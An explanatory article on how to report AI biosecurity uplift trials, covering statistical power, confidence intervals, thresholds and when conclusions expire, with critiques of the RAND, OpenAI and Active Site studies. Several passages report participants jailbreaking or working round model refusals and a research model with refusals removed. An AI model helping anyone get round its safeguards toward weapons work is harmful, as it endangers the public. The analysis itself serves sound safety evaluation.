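# Stating what AI biosecurity evaluations found, for which models, and for how long

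## What a biosecurity evaluation can and cannot conclude

AI biosecurity evaluations test whether a model could help a person make or use a biological weapon. Most concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models outscore specialists on some written tests of biology and laboratory procedure, and AI companies and governments worry that an untrained person could use a model to make up for missing expertise. Evaluators may score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions (a benchmark), ask experts to probe it for dangerous output (red-teaming), or compare how well two groups of people do a task, one with the model and one without. Studies with human participants address the worry most directly because they measure what people achieve, not only what a model can write. Their results often reach the public as a short verdict such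 as "no meaningful uplift".

A laboratory trial from the summer of 2025 shows how much such a verdict drops. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that 4 of 77 novices with LLMs completed the core tasks, which model the making of a virus, against 5 of 76 with the internet alone. Here are two ways to word that result:

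> LLMs give novices no meaningful uplift in making a virus.

Novices working alone in a laboratory with LLMs completed the core tasks at most 2.62 times as often as novices with only the internet (upper end of a 95% confidence interval). This result applies to the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models available between June and August 2025, used without safety classifiers and after four hours of training in LLM use.

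Only the second wording states the conditions under which the finding holds. (Safety classifiers are automated filters that block dangerous answers.) A reader of the first wording cannot tell which models the novices used, and will probably assume it covers whatever is on sale today. It also describes a set of separate laboratory tasks as "making a virus", which nobody in the trial did from end to end. And "no meaningful uplift" sounds like a measurement of roughly zero, when the data are consistent with LLMs having more than doubled the success rate. The wording in the abstract by Hong and colleagues, that mid-2025 LLMs "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures", falls somewhere between the two. It gives the date, the users and the kind of work, but no upper bound on the uplift.

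### Uplift, compared with what

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from using an AI model, compared with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. Participants who work without the model form the comparison arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of the term: in a paper from the research organisation RAND, it means any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves it for bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to the difference between one version of a model and the next, which involves no human participants.

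The size of an uplift depends on what the comparison group could use. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers experienced in running uplift studies, who described comparison groups with resources ranging from basic web search to help from human experts. One interviewee pointed to studies of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had software that completed their lines of code before Copilot, so any measured benefit is relative to that software rather than to writing code unaided.

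The strength of the comparison arm matters more as AI spreads into ordinary tools. Search engines now print AI-written summaries above their results, and Hong and colleagues had to block them to keep their internet arm free of AI. If a future study leaves such summaries in, its comparison arm will do better and its measured uplift will shrink, even if the AI arm does just as well as before. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, because the reference point rises gradually and hides a large increase in what people can do in absolute terms. A small uplift over a strong comparison arm is therefore weak evidence that the danger is low.

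### The conditions every conclusion carries

A conclusion from an uplift study rests on six conditions: the model generation, the elicitation effort, the users, the task stage, the comparison arm and the outcome measure. One sentence has room for all of them:

> With models M, elicited by E, users U at stage S did no more than X better than comparison B.

X includes the outcome measure, because "X better" is meaningless without saying better at what. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives reviewers a similar template, with slots for population, AI access, effect size, outcome, comparison and study period, and says that a claim that doesn't fit it probably overreaches. The sentence above differs from that template by giving an upper bound instead of an estimate and by including a separate slot for elicitation.

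M should be a list of named models, with their release dates and the safeguards that were running. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) explain in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for benchmark tests, that a test on a model that refuses dangerous questions may only measure the refusals, and an attacker who gets round them has access to a more capable system. A model can also change during a study. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw "the same" public model begin to refuse requests it had earlier carried out, and could no longer access the older version.

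Elicitation effort, E, is the work of getting a model's best performance: user training, tools, further training of the model, and the removal of refusals. It should have its own slot because the same model can perform very differently depending on how it is elicited. McCaslin and colleagues cite a finding that individual techniques, such as giving a model tools or having it reason in steps, can lift benchmark scores to the level of much larger models. In an uplift study, part of the elicitation depends on the participant's experience with AI. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of practice.

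U is difficult for a different reason. Would-be attackers do not volunteer for studies, so researchers recruit students or professionals as stand-ins, who differ from attackers in motive, time and resources. It is also unclear which kind of attacker they should represent. Results from undergraduates apply poorly to a trained biologist, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and may also apply poorly to an isolated person with no scientific education.

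Readers probably drop the task stage, S, more easily than any other condition. Public studies with human participants, including those of 2024, have mostly tested planning and finding information; few have had people handle physical materials in a wet lab. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that a study which finds no uplift on one pathway has not ruled it out on the pathways it didn't study. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most evaluations test how well models can guide people through designing and producing a pathogen in a laboratory. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, told the outlet that the operational side of bioweapon development is less well understood. The article gives the example of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made the nerve agent sarin but released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995 by a crude method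 that greatly limited the deaths. An evaluation of help with production would not have covered the release.

A study might measure how many people finish a whole task, how many reach a halfway point, or how experts score a written plan. A model can improve one of these results without improving the others. For example, it might help many novices past the first steps but hardly any to the end. The study would then find a substantial effect if it counted completed steps, but little or no effect if it counted finishers. Both results would be valid, so a conclusion has to state which measure it is based on.

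### Failing to find an effect and ruling one out

A null result means that researchers found no statistically significant difference. To test for significance, they assume the AI makes no difference and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If that would happen less than 5 percent of the time, they customarily call the gap significant. Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that this calculation can count against the assumption of no difference but can never confirm it. A non-significant result is expected if the AI has no effect, but also if it has an effect that the study is too small to detect.

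Suppose a trial gives 50 novices an AI model and another 50 only the internet, and 5 people in each group complete the task. The completion rate is 10 percent in both groups, which looks like "no uplift".

If the model doubled the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, the trial would probably not detect it. With groups this small, results vary so much by chance that a standard two-sided test at the 5 percent level would find a significant difference only about 29 percent of the time. This percentage is the trial's statistical power to detect a doubling. In about seven in ten such trials, the researchers would report no significant difference even though the model had doubled the success rate.

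A 95 percent confidence interval contains every effect size that a test at the 5 percent level would not reject, so its upper end is the largest effect compatible with the data. In the tied trial, the estimated risk ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's) is 1.0, and the interval runs from 0.31 to 3.2. A tie among 100 people is therefore compatible with a model that triples the success rate. The table shows the same tie with larger groups.

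| People per group | Successes in each group | Power to detect a true doubling | 95% interval for the risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | about 29% | 0.31 to 3.2 |
| 200 | 20 | about 80% | 0.56 to 1.8 |
| 500 | 50 | over 99% | 0.69 to 1.45 |

All three trials found "no significant difference". Only the second and third rule out a doubling, and none rules out an increase of a quarter. The real laboratory trial was closer to the top row. Hong and colleagues later calculated that it had about 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which is nearly the same as a doubling when success rates are that low.

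Some authors make the weaker claim that there is "no evidence of a difference". *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* argues that this is still too strong, because a non-significant gap is usually weak evidence *for* a difference. Suppose 8 of the 50 novices with AI had succeeded, compared with 5 of the 50 without. That gap would be far from statistically significant. The same proportions in groups of 500, 80 against 50, would be significant below the 1 percent level. The small trial would therefore provide some evidence of a difference, but too little to support a conclusion.

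Publishing the confidence interval next to the verdict is a partial remedy. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of experiments on how people read statistics, reports that readers who see intervals make fewer flat claims that an effect is present or absent. They still make mistakes, and many overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

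### Why "meaningful" needs a number beforehand

No statistical method can show that an effect is exactly zero, but researchers can show that it is smaller than a specified amount. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard procedure. The researcher first picks the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data reject effects that large in either direction. Biosecurity evaluations need to test only the upper direction, because the concern is that an AI model would make novices better at the task.

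In medicine, patients' experience sometimes provides a basis for setting the smallest effect that matters. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale, where 9 millimetres is the change at which patients begin to call themselves "slightly better" rather than "equal". Biosecurity has no such basis, and Hong and colleagues note the lack of consensus on what would count as meaningful uplift for a novice. Someone has to choose a number by judging how much extra risk is tolerable, which statistics cannot determine.

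When researchers choose the threshold also matters. In a fictional report written as an example, McCaslin and colleagues list an uplift of 30 percentage points among the signs of elevated concern. The tied trial of 50 against 50 rules out an uplift that large, because its interval runs from about minus 12 to plus 12 percentage points, but it cannot rule out a tripling when uplift is measured as a ratio. Someone who picks the threshold after seeing the data can report either "meaningful uplift excluded" or "inconclusive" without misreporting any figures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends that researchers fix one primary outcome and a threshold of practical significance before the experiment begins.

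The same guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.5 percent for new claims, instead of the usual 5 percent, on the grounds that false alarms would set bad precedents in a young field. But a stricter threshold also makes a real danger easier to miss, so a null result from a misuse study is less reassuring. At 0.5 percent, the 50-per-group trial would detect a true doubling only about 8 percent of the time, and a trial with 200 per group would detect it about half the time. To compensate, the guidelines tell researchers to use larger samples. They also suggest considering equivalence tests when the claim is that an effect is small.

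After trial runs with volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how an AI system changes the way people work. It argues that regulators and designers do not currently face a go/no-go decision that depends on one answer. Detailed description is valuable, particularly for learning why people fail, but a purely descriptive study cannot supply X, so it should not claim "no meaningful uplift" either.

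### Expired and refuted conclusions

An uplift study tests a particular model with particular people at a particular time, so its conclusion can stop being usable without having been wrong. A conclusion has expired when its stated conditions no longer match the situation a reader wants to know about, and has been refuted when better evidence gathered under those conditions contradicts it.

The invented trial with 200 people per group led to the conclusion that the model raised the success rate by a factor of no more than 1.8. Suppose that a year later another team tests a newer model and finds that it triples the success rate. The first conclusion still holds for the old model, but it has expired as a guide to current ones. Suppose instead that the other team reruns the original trial on several thousand people, with the same model, training, kind of participant, task and comparison, and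 measures a factor of 2.5 with a narrow interval around it. That result refutes the conclusion. If someone instead discovers from logs that half the internet group in the original trial had secretly used chatbots, the conclusion loses its support, and nobody knows whether it is true.

New models are the most visible reason a finding expires, but it can also expire as people become more familiar with LLMs. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that, for this reason, repeating a study with the same group six months later would already give a different answer. Another distinguished how well people can use AI for a task today from how well they would use the same model after a few more years of practice. A trial measures how well people use the model now, but a decision to release it depends heavily on how well they would use it with that practice, especially if anyone can download and keep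 it.

"LLMs give novices no meaningful uplift" is a poor way to state a finding because it doesn't name the models tested. The claim therefore also covers models released later. If a later study finds that a new model does help novices, the claim is either false or defensible only because "meaningful" is vague enough to exclude that help.

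## Early experiments on attack planning and information gathering

In late January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment comparing people who had an LLM and the internet with people who had the internet alone. Both experiments used 2023 models and asked only for written work. RAND's participants planned a biological attack, and OpenAI's looked up the information needed for one. AI companies have since replaced those models several times, so neither result is a guide to current systems.

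### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, describes an exercise in which teams of three played malicious groups and wrote a plan for an attack. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. Each scenario had three main teams, making 12 in total. One team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called "LLM A", and one had the internet and "LLM B". The suggested main team was a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of LLMs. Three extra teams with unusual mixes of skills worked on the third scenario, all with an LLM. Every team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

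Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged the biology and four judged the operation, meaning everything else an attack requires. They scored the plans separately, met for two days to argue over their differences, then gave final scores. Mouton and colleagues calculated a viability score by multiplying the average biology and operation scores and taking the square root. A plan with 3 for biology and 3 for operation gets 3.0, while a plan with 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, because an attack fails if either half fails.

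| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight main teams with an LLM averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams. If LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64 percent of the time. No team's plan reached 7, where the "satisfactory" part of the scale begins.

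Twelve teams are too few to reveal a modest benefit. Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. But the sample could not reliably detect even a 1.0-point gain. An observed gap of about 1.0 would have been just large enough to be statistically significant, and a true gain of 1.0 would have produced a gap that large only about half the time. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the 12 scores runs from a loss of about 1.25 points to a gain of about 0.8.

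That interval is for the average of two models, but an attacker could pick the better one. For LLM A alone, comparing its four teams with the four internet-only teams, the interval extends to a gain of about 2.0 points. That would raise the average internet-only plan from 3.5 to 5.5, higher than any plan in the exercise scored.

The viability score also combined two opposite results. Teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than internet-only teams on operations and 0.50 points lower on biology. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Mouton and colleagues suggest that the operations difference may be random variation. They may well be right, but four teams per group are too few to tell.

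The result for LLM A partly measures its safeguards, which is a further reason for caution. The chat logs show that LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. One team reported that the model was "really hard to jailbreak", which means getting round its refusals by wording requests in special ways. LLM B answered more freely, but its users lost time checking its answers. Mouton and colleagues did not test any model without safeguards, or one trained further for the task.

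### The team that knew language models

Partway through the study, RAND added a team skilled at jailbreaking but with no background in biology or operations. This team worked on the third scenario with LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. The main team with the same model and scenario scored 3.24.

Mouton and colleagues concluded from the chat logs and from talking to the team that skill at jailbreaking had not influenced its performance. They therefore reject the explanation that the extra two points were uplift the other teams missed because they did not know how to get it out of the model. They attributed the biology score to careful reading of published gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new properties), and found that the team had not relied on the model for its main tactics either.

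The score is also less reliable than the others. The team started and finished late, so only four experts marked its plan, without the formal discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Taking half a point off 5.24 would leave about 4.7, which would still be the best result in the third scenario but no longer the best overall.

This result does not show whether greater elicitation effort would have produced uplift. To find out, RAND would have needed several such teams, some with the model and some without. The exercise does show that the choice of people could change a score by two points, about nine times the measured difference between having an LLM and not having one. Variation that large between teams would make a real effect of elicitation hard to detect. For elicitation, the main teams had only a two-page introduction to prompting and jailbreaking,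 and a chat window.

The two other extra teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs. The team using LLM A scored 2.12 and the team using LLM B scored 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest results of the exercise. No similar team worked with the internet alone, so the results don't show whether these teams would have done worse without an LLM. The exercise therefore provides no estimate of uplift for untrained people, who are central to concerns about LLMs.

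### Why RAND's result came without an expiry date

Mouton and colleagues conclude that planning a biological attack was "beyond the capability frontier" of the LLMs available in summer 2023, meaning that those models could not usefully help with it. They note that they did not measure how far beyond the frontier it was, and that the next models might be good enough or the task might be so complex that LLMs never manage it.

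Estimating how long a finding of no effect will hold for new models requires knowing both how fast models improve and how far the tested model was from the ability at which help with planning starts to matter. For example, if that threshold were 70 points on a hypothetical scale, studies of a model at 65 and a model at 20 would both find no effect, and their published results could be identical. But if new models gained 10 points a year, the first finding would stop holding for them after six months and the second after five years.

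If RAND had named the models, other researchers could have filled the gap later by running LLM A and LLM B on newer tests of biological skill and comparing them with their successors. Mouton and colleagues withheld the names because they were studying LLMs in general and did not want to create misconceptions about the risk of any one product. Their reason is understandable, but without the names, readers cannot compare the tested models with earlier and later ones.

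The evidence for the conclusion is also weaker than its wording suggests. Mouton and colleagues offer three explanations for their null result that do not depend on what the models could do. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the design may have kept them from developing a realistic plan, or attacks may be very hard to plan. The researchers acknowledge that either of the first two could produce a null result even if the models were dangerous. They are therefore more cautious in their closing pages than in their headline finding, and write that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

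Because the 2024 study did not measure how far the tested models were from giving an attacker meaningful help, its finding could safely be relied on only until a more capable model was released, which happened within months. In December 2025 RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), whose title states nearly the opposite of the 2024 finding. Brent and McKelvey argue that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security because they rely on inadequate benchmarks and assume that weapons work depends on know-how that nobody can write down. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They did not repeat the planning exercise, and their claim concerns later models, so they have not refuted the earlier result, and both papers could be right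 about the models they describe.

### OpenAI's test of information gathering

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger and much shorter experiment with 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and the other 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 randomly chosen people had GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Each participant worked alone on five written tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Each task covered one stage of making a biological threat: ideation (choosing an approach), acquisition, magnification (producing more of the agent), formulation and release. The tasks involved different agents so that nobody would learn a complete process.

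Experts who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy and completeness. Accuracy meant including every key step, and completeness meant including the details needed to carry those steps out. The researchers also measured innovation, the time taken, and how difficult participants found the tasks.

| Average gain with GPT-4 (ten-point scale) | Experts | Students |
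|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI found no clear effect on the other three measures. The gain in completeness may be partly an artefact, because LLMs write long answers while people using a search engine don't always record everything they find. On two of the five tasks, magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 were about as accurate as experts without it. But OpenAI warns against reading much into its student results, because the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

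The table shows a larger gain from GPT-4 for experts than for students, but the two groups used different versions of the model. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version with its refusals in place. Some students spent much of their time trying to get around the refusals. By one count, about 10 percent of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1 percent of the experts'. About half of the students used LLMs every day, but very few of the experts did. The gap between 0.88 and 0.25 could therefore come from training in biology, the safeguards, experience with LLMs, or chance.

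Other features of the design probably reduced the measured gains. GPT-4 had no access to tools such as web browsing or data analysis, and some participants who had the model did not use it. The marking rule for accuracy may also have hidden some improvement. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points out that a participant who missed an early step but got everything after it right would score about the same as one who got nothing right. OpenAI justifies the rule on the grounds that an early failure would stop a real attempt. The rule is better suited to measuring whether one person could succeed alone than to detecting where a model helps.

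OpenAI tested whether people could find and write down information, not whether they could carry out the work. Later studies examined the work itself. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes assessments at Los Alamos National Laboratory, begun in July 2024, of how the newer model GPT-4o could help people with standard experimental tasks such as keeping cells alive in culture. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is now better evidence about novices than OpenAI's experiment, because it used newer models and involved physical work at the bench. However, the trial did not study people with PhDs, the group for whom OpenAI measured the larger gain.

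### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI reported that none of its differences were statistically significant, and critics soon objected to how it had reached that conclusion. It had compared people with and without GPT-4 separately for each combination of five tasks, five measures and two groups, making 50 comparisons. Even if GPT-4 made no difference, two or three of the 50 would be expected to appear significant at a 5 percent threshold.

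To prevent such false alarms, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons, the threshold falls from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. This makes missing real effects much more likely. Suppose GPT-4 truly raised scores on one task by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores typically vary from person to person). With 25 people in each group, a test like OpenAI's would detect that gain about 54 percent of the time at the ordinary threshold and about 8 percent at the corrected one.

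In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and not corrected for multiple comparisons. Citing this footnote, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons with no particular hypothesis and report whichever one succeeds. He said OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether an LLM makes people more accurate, and so needed only one test. He concluded that OpenAI had understated the risk, probably by accident.

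Marcus is right that the correction doesn't fit the main question. OpenAI's readers mostly wanted to know whether GPT-4 helped overall, and the correction is suited to finding the particular tasks and measures on which it helped. But OpenAI listed five measures without naming a primary one. Accuracy is the natural choice, but choosing it after the results are known leaves some room to pick a favorable result, which the correction is meant to prevent. The uncorrected result is best read as moderate evidence that the research version of GPT-4 helped experts. Marcus called for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test.

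Two of his supporting arguments are weaker. First, he noted that OpenAI had also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, and that among experts this number was higher with GPT-4 on all five tasks. He compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If the more capable experts happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on every task. Second, he observed that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to reach that score on the formulation task. That ratio comes from 4 of 25 people against 1 of 25, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the GPT-4 group's favour about 17 percent of the time.

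His remaining points hold regardless of the threshold. A non-significant result from groups of 25 cannot show that GPT-4 is harmless, and even a firm result for GPT-4 implies nothing about GPT-5.

OpenAI appears not to have answered Marcus publicly, but it had already conceded much of what he said in its write-up. It noted that standard statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms, while in a test for danger, missing a real effect may be much worse. It also interpreted its results as a sign that the research version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats".

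The summary at the top of OpenAI's write-up is harder to defend. There, OpenAI states that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. "At most" implies an upper limit, but 0.88 is the average gain OpenAI observed, and the true gain could be higher. OpenAI said the study could detect only very large effects, so it could not rule out a moderate one. "Mild" has no agreed meaning here either, since OpenAI acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

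### The conclusions with their conditions

Walsh thought that both organisations had overstated their results, because RAND had tested planning and OpenAI had tested access to information, while their conclusions referred to attacks and to the creation of threats. The fill-in sentence corrects this by naming the stage along with the other conditions. RAND's conclusion becomes:

One study tested two LLMs available in summer 2023 but did not disclose their names or versions. Three-person teams of mixed expertise received a two-page introduction to prompting and jailbreaking, then wrote attack plans using the LLMs with their safeguards in place. Their plans scored at most 0.8 points higher for viability, on a nine-point scale, than plans by similar teams with the internet alone.

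The 0.8 is the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the two models together. Mouton and colleagues stated no upper limit and did not say how large a gain would have worried them. The sentence would lose its support if the internet-only teams were weaker or stronger planners than the other teams to begin with. With only four internet-only teams, that is a real possibility, and Mouton and colleagues suspected that the one in the fourth scenario had underperformed.

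OpenAI's conclusion needs two sentences, because its two groups used different models:

Biologists with PhDs, each working alone, answered written questions. Those given a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy, on a ten-point scale, than similar biologists with only the internet. No upper limit on this difference was stated. The biologists using GPT-4 had brief training, and the model had no tools. The exact version of GPT-4 and the method of removing refusals were not disclosed.

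Students using the standard June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher (*upper limit not stated*) than similar students with only the internet. The GPT-4 group received the same training, answered the same questions individually, and used the model with its refusals in place and without tools.

Both results are averages, but the template asks for a maximum. OpenAI's footnote allows a rough estimate for the experts. If the significant difference in total accuracy was the experts' 0.88, the upper end of its 95 percent interval is at most about 1.9 points. The published averages are not enough to set even a rough limit for the students.

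## Two human trials with 2025 models: laboratory work and computer tasks

In February 2026, two research teams published trials of whether 2025 LLMs help novices with biology, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Hong and colleagues, at the non-profit Active Site, concluded that LLMs had not substantially increased novices' success at laboratory work. Eight days later, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported "substantial uplift" on biology problems that novices worked on at a computer. The company Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio ran that study. The two trials used many of the same models, but the novices did different work and the researchers measured success differently. These differences explain most of the conflict but not all of it, because LLMs also gave no visible help with a part of the laboratory work that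 novices could do at a desk.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

One of the laboratory trial's authors explains why it was run in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

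Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Each worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. They received goals and safety training but no procedures, and had to work out which materials to ask for. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used an LLM.

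There were five tasks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a final exercise in measuring RNA. The primary outcome, which the researchers fixed in advance, was success at all three core tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With LLMs | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
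|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the primary outcome. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with LLMs and five without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, points out that with so few finishers, one or two lucky participants can swing a result. If two more people had finished in the LLM group and one fewer in the internet group, the risk ratio would have been about 1.5 instead of 0.79.

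The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture. If LLMs made no difference, the LLM group would have a lead at least this large by chance 5.9 percent of the time, just above the customary 5 percent threshold. But Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only whether the LLM group did better, and the usual two-sided test would roughly double that figure.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the lead in cell culture was larger (80 percent against 63 percent) and statistically significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, partly because it excludes people who dropped out, possibly because their work was going badly. The researchers also tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, reasoning that each task is a separate skill. The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used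 in 2024 would lower the threshold for four tests to 0.0125, which this result would not meet.

Even so, the LLM group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The most likely explanation is that LLM access helped modestly with cell culture.

### Progress short of the finish

Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The LLM group was ahead on 21 of them, all but the last step of molecular cloning. Active Site reports 16 of 17, probably because it counts only the three core tasks, which have 17 steps in total.

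Twenty-one out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, and the same people worked on all the tasks. Treating the steps as independent would be similar to the mistake Marcus made when he compared OpenAI's five results to five coin tosses. The first steps are also easy to pass, since a participant could pass two of them by starting a task and asking for materials, even the wrong ones.

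Analyzing each task separately avoids counting the same progress several times. In this analysis, the probability that LLM users tended to get further was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. LLMs therefore probably helped novices get started and make progress. Hong and colleagues argue that this matters even if nobody finishes, because people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually. They could not test this because their trial ended after eight weeks.

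### What the null result leaves open

Before the trial, the researchers estimated from pilot simulations that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. Outside forecasters gave lower estimates, 12 and 27 percent, but these were also far too high.

| Task | Assumed: internet, LLM | Observed: internet, LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53%, 58% | 55%, 69% |
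| Molecular cloning | 58.5%, 85.5% | 18%, 16% |
| Virus production | 42%, 63% | 12%, 18% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8%, 40.4% | 6.6%, 5.2% |

The researchers' assumptions were furthest off for molecular cloning. Fewer than one in five people in each group succeeded at it, though the researchers had expected it to be the easiest core task and the one where LLMs helped most.

To have a 90 percent chance of detecting the assumed rise in the success rate from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, the researchers needed about 75 people per group, and they recruited 76 and 77. But a trial of that size is much less able to detect an effect when hardly anyone succeeds. Hong and colleagues recalculated its power from the internet group's actual success rate and expressed the effects as odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and an odds ratio is one group's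 odds divided by the other's.

An odds ratio of 2 would raise the completion rate from 6.6 percent to about 12.3 percent. Hong and colleagues put the chance of detecting an increase of that size at 36 percent, and the chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 at 73 percent.

Even 36 percent seems too high. Because so few people finished, the researchers replaced their planned test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts but is stricter. With that test, the power to detect an odds ratio of 2 is about 23 percent. To reach the planned 90 percent power with the planned test, the trial would have needed about 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as it had.

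The null result is still evidence against large effects. The 95 percent interval for the difference in completion runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with LLMs to 6.9 points better, so it excludes the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for. It doesn't exclude a doubling of a low success rate.

### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with starting assumptions to calculate a probability for each possible effect size. If the model is right, the true effect size has a 95 percent probability of falling within its 95 percent credible interval.

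In the model, LLMs multiply the success rate on a "typical" task, meaning a hypothetical new task of the same kind, by an estimated 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that LLMs help at all is 85.5 percent. For completing the three core tasks, the estimated multiplier is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

The second estimate differs from the observed result, in which the LLM group completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as the internet group, because the statistical model estimates the effect on each task partly from the results on the others, where LLM users mostly did better. This is sensible if LLMs help about equally with every task, but the molecular cloning results give reason to doubt that they do. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so 1.42 is best treated as an informed estimate and not as the result of a planned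 test.

In the paper, 2.62 is coincidentally both the upper limit for completing all three core tasks, calculated directly from the counts, and the Bayesian upper limit for a typical single task. A claim that the trial ruled out effects above 2.6 is therefore ambiguous unless the limit is specified.

### "Mid-2025" covers a mixture of models

The LLM group began in June with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, with 12 of the 39 sessions left, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, with five left. Participants could switch between models or use several at once. OpenAI's models produced about 42 percent of the text, Gemini 2.5 about 33 percent and Claude about 26 percent.

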